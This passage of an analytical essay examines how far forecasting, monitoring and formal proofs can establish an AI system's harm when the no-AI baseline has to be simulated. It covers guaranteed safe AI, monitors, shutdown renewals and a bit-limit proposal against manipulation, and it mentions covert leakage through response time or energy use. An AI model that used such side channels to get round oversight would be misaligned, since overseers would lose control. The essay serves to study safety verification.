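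Rerunning a simulated world with the same draws gives an exact answer, but in some worlds nobody could have predicted it. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, study systems in which small differences grow rapidly. If a difference doubles every turn, an error of one part in a million becomes about a million times larger in 20 turns. They find that an analyst who knows the system's equations but has slightly wrong parameter values can track what actually happened accurately and still be badly wrong about the alternative. A forecaster who gets the exact answer in such a world may just be lucky, so it is fairer to score forecasters on the distribution of outcomes they predict.

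### Artificial societies with known causes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used simulated societies to test the methods of social science. In its Ground Truth programme, four teams built the societies and two other teams studied them without knowing how they worked. The researchers had to gather their own evidence, as they would in a real society, and could ask for surveys, interviews and experiments. Naugle (2020), who worked on the evaluation at Sandia National Laboratories, describes three tests:

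- Explain: find the variables in the simulation and the causal links between them.
- Predict: answer questions such as how many people a disease will infect, or how popularity would change if the richest 10% lost $500.
- Prescribe: recommend actions that achieve a goal, such as directing government aid so as to minimize hurricane casualties.

Most of the variables that the researchers named existed in the simulations, though they missed others. They did much worse at finding causal links, even though they could run experiments that would be impossible in a real country. Anyone who builds a world model of a real society may have the same difficulty, which matters because the links determine what the model predicts when somebody removes the AI.

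Better causal explanations were not clearly associated with better predictions, though in some cases they were associated with slightly better prescriptions. Naugle points out that causal knowledge may not have helped, or the teams may not have used it. The evaluation was still in progress, and with two research teams, four simulations and three rounds, there were at most 24 results to compare, so the results can't show that causal knowledge is useless for prediction. They still give a reason to test a model's causal links separately from its predictions, because good predictions may not depend on those links.

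The first round was harder than the organizers expected, partly because the researchers didn't know what to ask about an unfamiliar world. The organizers therefore asked the simulation teams not to make the second round much more complex. Naugle leaves to future work the question of whether methods that do well in simulations are also useful in reality.

### Whether the skill transfers to real institutions

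The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on FOCUS, said in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that it takes a "leap of faith" to expect people who reason well about simulated worlds to do better in the real one. He thought the ultimate validation would be for participants to reason better about counterfactuals when they returned to the real world.

Some evidence suggests that skill at forecasting real events overlaps with skill at forecasting simulated ones. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) reports that superforecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities both for world events and for outcomes in simulations of complex social systems. But these forecasters had already done well on real events, so their success doesn't show that practice in simulations improves judgement about real events.

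Lee and colleagues compared language models' scores on ordinary Freeciv questions with their scores on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasts. Across 30 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

General ability may explain most of this correlation. Rankings on a general index of AI capabilities had a correlation of 0.48 with the Freeciv scores and 0.68 with ForecastBench. If we adjust for the index, the correlation of 0.43 falls to:

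(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16

This figure is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, but it is too small to distinguish from zero with 30 models. None of these comparisons covers the questions about interventions, so they don't show that a model that scores well in Freeciv can predict the effects of removing a real AI system.

Karger could start from 300 examples because every game had the same rules. An analyst who wants to know how firms would have behaved without a widely used AI system has no collection of similar societies to start from, so a forecaster whose success in FOCUS came from such examples might lose most of that advantage on this kind of question.

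A convincing test of whether forecasting skill transfers from simulated worlds to the real one would use real experiments. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters either to practise in simulated worlds or to spend the same time on ordinary forecasting. Both groups would then predict unpublished control-group results from real trials. To test whether the skill extends to institutions, some trials would have to allow firms or public agencies to respond, because success at predicting individuals' survey answers would be little evidence of skill at predicting what a regulator would do. Researchers could also use these trials to test whether language models that score better on simulated interventions predict real effects better, after adjusting for general ability.

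Many questions about AI will never be tested in a trial. To motivate careful forecasts on such questions, Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring. They divide accurate forecasters into two separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median forecast. If she expects the others to research the question carefully and give their honest best estimates, she should do the same.

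Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. They then had superforecasters use the method to estimate how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They consider the resulting ranking sound even in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies the government did not adopt.

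Forecasters asked to predict deaths "if the government requires masks" may give a high number because governments require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues therefore ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. Similarly, a question about incidents "if the company withdraws its AI tool" could lead to high forecasts because companies withdraw tools that cause trouble.

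Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who knows that a rival has secretly cancelled its own tool can expect a better score by ignoring this if the other group is unlikely to know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, as it might be for a company secret, the whole group misses it about 60% of the time. If both groups wrongly believe that the rival would have released its tool, they will still earn high scores because they agree with each other.

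## What a proof of harmlessness establishes when its baseline is simulated

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to certify AI systems by proof where possible, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. In their formal definition, a safety specification takes the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number falls in a permitted range. The calculation uses only the policy and the world model, so the real world doesn't enter into it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

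In the earlier example, a company's AI tool led to 120 incidents, some of which a rival's tool might have caused anyway. In a world model that puts the chance of the rival's release at 0.5, the tool adds 45 incidents on average, and a verifier can prove that this is within the limit of 50. If the true chance is 0.35, the tool adds 55.5 on average, which exceeds the limit. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a false premise about the chance of the rival's release.

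Proving a limit on added incidents requires correct predictions for both the world with the tool and the world without it, while a limit on total incidents requires them only for the world with the tool. Errors also build up over time. If the world model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong each month, Dalrymple and colleagues would expect a year-long proof to hold in reality with a probability of at least 0.99¹², or about 89%. If the simulated baseline has the same error rate, the guarantee for a comparison falls to 77%, because each world has an 11.4% chance of going wrong and the two chances may add up. Developers also need evidence for the error rate, which they can collect directly for only one of the two worlds.

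### Monitoring checks only one world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring an AI system after deployment for signs that its world model is inaccurate. If any appear, a trusted backup takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would invalidate an earlier safety assessment. A monitor could detect this change because it would happen on roads where the vehicles are in use.

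A monitor could not detect the mistake about the rival. Suppose an analyst initially considers 0.35 and 0.5 equally likely values for the chance of the rival's release. Both versions of the model predict 120 incidents a year with the tool, or ten a month. They assign the same probability to any number the monitor records, so the analyst would still consider them equally likely after a year of perfect data. The alarm would go off if incidents rose to 15 a month, but not if the tool were adding 55.5 incidents a year instead of 45.

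Monitoring can still provide indirect evidence about the baseline. If the model wrongly predicts what the rival does while the tool is on the market, its baseline deserves less trust. Accurate predictions support the baseline, but less strongly than wrong ones count against it. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates. A comparative claim has the further problem that every prediction anyone has checked is about the world with the AI.

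Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless a new proof succeeds. A short period leaves less time for predictions to go wrong. But if the baseline is a world that never had the AI, after five years of monthly renewals the model has to simulate five years of that world. A developer could avoid this by comparing keeping the AI on with switching it off today, a comparison that a short outage could test.

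However, comparing outcomes with the AI on and off today doesn't show whether adopting it caused harm. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 105 errors a month with an AI adviser and would make 100 if the hospital had never bought it. If the hospital switched it off now, they would make 130, because they have relied on it for years. Every monthly proof would correctly show that keeping the AI prevents 25 errors, even though buying it added five.

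### Choosing what to prove

Developers who can't test the baseline can still choose how much a proof depends on it. Suppose a regulator demands a proof for each of four kinds of advice a medical chatbot might give, and 1,000 patients want each kind. The developer's main model predicts that patients without the chatbot would search online. Two other models predict they would phone a nurse or use a rival's chatbot. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would do well in each case.

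| Advice | With the chatbot | Searching online | Phoning a nurse | Rival's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take medicine | 980 | 950 | 960 | 970 |
| Whether to see a doctor | 940 | 800 | 900 | 930 |
| Changing a dose | 800 | 500 | 700 | 850 |
| Stopping a drug | 600 | 720 | 750 | 580 |

The easiest claim to prove is that at least as many patients do well with the advice as would do well searching online. Every kind of advice passes this test except advice on stopping a drug. If the main model is right, advice that passes doesn't lower the number of patients who do well, but the proof doesn't limit how many individuals it harms. Advice on doses has the same success rates as the two treatments discussed earlier, 80% against 50%, so it could harm anywhere from none to 200 of the 1,000 patients.

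A regulator who wants to protect individuals could require proof that the advice harms at most 50 patients in the worst case that these rates allow. In this example, the worst case is that everyone who does badly with the chatbot would have done well without it. The advice would then harm 20 patients for reminders, 60 for advice on seeing a doctor, 200 for doses and 400 for stopping a drug, so only reminders pass. This guarantee is strong, and here it doesn't depend on the simulated baseline, because it counts every bad outcome as harm. But the requirement also excludes most of the benefit. If patients would otherwise search online, the three helpful kinds of advice let 470 more patients do well, and reminders account for only 30 of them.

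Even reminders pass only because the model allows only some patient responses to them. If it allowed any response, such as taking a double dose, the verifier could not rule out that all 1,000 patients would do badly, so nothing the chatbot could say would pass.

A less drastic option is to prove the claim about averages in all three models of what patients would do without the chatbot. This forbids advice on doses, because the rival's chatbot would do better. The guarantee holds if any of the three models is right, or if the truth is a mixture of them. The guarantee doesn't cover possibilities that the developer left out. If hospitals would have set up an advice line through which 960 patients did well, the chatbot's advice on seeing a doctor would still pass, even though it would make patients worse off on average. Adding a model can only restrict the advice further, so developers have a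 reason to keep the set small. A regulator should therefore have a say in which models are included.

The regulator could also keep the limit of 50 harmed patients and declare an assumption about how each patient's outcome with the AI relates to their outcome without it. If every patient keeps the same rank in both cases, only advice on stopping a drug harms anybody, and the other three kinds pass, as they did when the proof was about averages. If the two outcomes are unrelated, advice on seeing a doctor passes, with an expected 800 × 0.06 = 48 patients harmed, but advice on doses fails, with an expected 500 × 0.2 = 100. Each guarantee holds only if its assumption is true, and no trial can check that.

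Straitouri and colleagues' main assumption about AI shortlists is another declaration of this kind. Under it, a developer can meet any limit on harm by lengthening the lists, though longer lists are less useful to the expert.

| What the verifier has to prove | Advice that passes | Extra patients who do well, compared with searching online |
|---|---|---|
| The average is no lower than with online search | reminders, seeing a doctor, doses | 470 |
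| The average is no lower in any of the three models | reminders, seeing a doctor | 170 |
| At most 50 harmed in the worst case | reminders | 30 |
| At most 50 harmed if everyone keeps the same rank | reminders, seeing a doctor, doses | 470 |
| At most 50 harmed if the outcomes are unrelated | reminders, seeing a doctor | 170 |

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm includes a default utility, so a verifier can rule out harm without simulating a baseline if it proves that nobody will fall below the default. This could work for a heating system that has to keep every home above a set temperature, but not for a medical chatbot, because some patients will do badly whatever advice they get.

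### Bounds over a series of decisions

Worst-case bounds are harder to calculate when an AI makes many decisions in a row. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) studies processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. To cover every causal model that fits these probabilities, an analyst has to consider every function that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. With ten states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ such functions. The paper derives formulas that give the exact bounds without searching through these functions.

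The bounds are often useless without further assumptions. In one example, a process in state 0 could have moved to any of three states, and it moved to state 1. From state 1, the process normally moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, the probability that it would have moved to state 0 if it had been in state 1 instead could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the probability for state 2. The Gumbel-max rule, which modellers often use to get a single answer, gives 0.35 and 0.65.

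Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, one of which, counterfactual monotonicity, is enough to settle this case. It says, in part, that an outcome that could have happened but didn't cannot become more likely than usual in the alternative world. The process could have moved to state 0 or state 2 and did neither, so their probabilities in that world cannot exceed their usual values of 0.4 and 0.6. Since the two must add up to 1, they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The assumption removes all the uncertainty without any new data, which is convenient for a verifier but should worry anyone who relies on the proof.

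A later paper by the same researchers, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also allows for probabilities estimated from limited data. For example, one model of sepsis treatment may imply that changing one dose would have prevented a bad outcome, while another that fits the same data implies that the outcome would have happened anyway. The method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to the desired result in every model the data allow. It comes close to what a proof about a baseline needs, but it keeps the two assumptions. Without them, the bounds tend to be loose or to run from 0 to 1, and they get looser with each step.

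### The dispute over modelling people

Critics doubt that any world model can represent people well enough to support a proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, points out that existing proofs cover software, not what happens when people use it. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so the proof did not address the other 80%.

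People are harder to model than rockets. A proof that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone has to cover everyone who might read it. Dickson notes that a user could post the answer on social media, include it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so developers would not know whose minds to model. Dickson adds that they could not get the data either. Google researchers took several years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same level of detail.

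This last argument sets too high a standard, since we can estimate how a traveller would respond to a higher fare without mapping her brain. One commenter made a similar complaint about Dickson's biology example. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years, but the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. Knowing whose behaviour matters is a more serious difficulty, especially for a baseline, because people who would have acted differently without an AI system may never have come into contact with it. An engineer who would have founded a competing company is one example.

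In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal methods as one tool among several, but objects that somebody using a world model still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather list the possible threats and examine each one directly.

Nora Ammann, a contributor to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model doesn't predict the temperature. A model that allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this idea to people. They think it "dubious" that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose modelling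 each person with a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all.

Proving that a car near a school can always stop in time doesn't require predicting what any child will do, but it does require a correct minimum for how far ahead a child might step out. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and then slows by 20 feet per second every second. If a child might step out at any moment, but never less than 15 feet ahead, the car can always stop in time at 11 mph. If the distance might be only 5 feet, the safe speed is about 5 mph. If a child might step out directly in front of the bumper, no speed is safe.

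This proof concerns only what happens with the car on the road. Over-approximating a baseline is much less helpful, because the model must then include the possibility that, without the AI, everyone would have acted sensibly and avoided the bad outcome. Every bad outcome then counts against the AI, as it did for the medical chatbot in the worst case.

Ammann also limits the claim to suitable domains, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes these predictable, and she does not think it promising for chatbots. If a million people each have an independent 30% chance of following some advice, the share who follow it will almost certainly be between 29.8% and 30.2%. But if they all copy the same celebrity, everyone or no one could follow it. Large numbers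 also don't help when the baseline depends on one rival or one regulator. Her limits therefore exclude many of the cases in which judging harm requires simulating other people.

Narrowing the question works better for machines. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, replied that a board of experts would list safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This good answer needs no baseline. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a fixed list of messages whose effects researchers had already measured, so it could not compose new replies.

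In another reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a critic can dispute a stated 0.5 chance of the rival's release more easily than a vague assurance. They also propose building uncertainty about the model into the proof. But if nobody can narrow down that chance, no proof that accounts for this uncertainty can show that the tool stays within the limit of 50.

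They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems become dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is less convincing for baselines. An AI that plans well has to predict the consequences of its future actions. It doesn't need to know how society would have developed if nobody had built it, so its success would be little evidence that anyone can simulate that world.

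In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project. He also said that monitoring would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because someone has to keep checking the conditions of a conditional guarantee. For a comparative guarantee, though, half of the conditions are about the world without the AI system, which nobody can monitor.

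### A sound over-approximation of human psychology

Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The over-approximation "people might do anything" is certainly sound, but nearly every proof fails under it, so a useful one has to correctly rule out some behaviour.

One reader tried to construct such an answer from Ammann's post. The reader assumed that no message carrying less than N bits can manipulate a person. Ammann had suggested requiring the AI to prove that its answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit each time. If nobody uses it more than N times, everyone stays within the limit.

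The same reader pointed out several problems. Nobody knows a safe value for N, and it probably depends on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may do more damage than 1,000 in a year. An AI could also pass on information through its response time or energy use. The proposal would also be burdensome, since an ordinary 300-word reply contains about 1,500 bits if English carries roughly one bit per letter.

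The limit also covers only manipulation. If a patient asks "Can I stop taking these pills?", the one-bit answer "Yes" may be medically correct, but she might misunderstand it and stop taking a different drug as well. To say whether the answer harmed her, someone would still have to work out what she would have done without it.

Researchers have made more progress with narrow tasks. To plan for autonomous agents that work alongside humans, *FormIDEAble* (2026) uses social identity theory, which explains behaviour partly by the groups people feel they belong to. The method allows for uncertainty about people's social identity and guarantees that safety constraints are met by treating them as a problem of reaching a goal within a cost limit. This guarantee depends on the theory being right about how people cooperate, which is easier to test for a team with a defined task than for a whole society.

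People also react to what a machine appears to intend. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that world models for robots must represent these reactions, because they change with the robot's path. In the baseline, the same people would be reacting to a human colleague or another company's robot, so even a well-tested model of how they react to this robot might not apply.

### Marking the untested parts of a model

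The *Singapore Consensus* described world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that keep track of where their models are reliable. It describes a warehouse robot that learns a model of its surroundings while a verifier checks the model. The agent would keep a set of models that fit its data, and change its behaviour only if the verifier can certify an improvement in all of them. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts may use the shortcut at times when the robot has never been there, so the verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified.

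This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods of certifying improvements need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. But the approach is well suited to comparing an AI system with its replacement, because the developer has plenty of records of the current system and so has observed the baseline. Small increases can still add up. If each of ten updates is allowed to add two incidents a month, the last version could cause 20 more a month than the first, and none of the ten proofs would establish how either compares with having no AI.

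Under Delgrange's rule, the whole baseline in that last comparison is uncertified. The robot can collect data by exploring the shortcut, but nobody can collect data from a society that never had the AI. A verifier can still prove what the baseline would have to be like for the claim to hold. For the company and its rival, it can prove that the added harm stays within 50 if and only if the chance of the rival's release is at least 3/7. The certificate would then list the 120 incidents as a prediction that monitoring can check and the chance of the release as one that it cannot, so a regulator would know which evidence to ask for.
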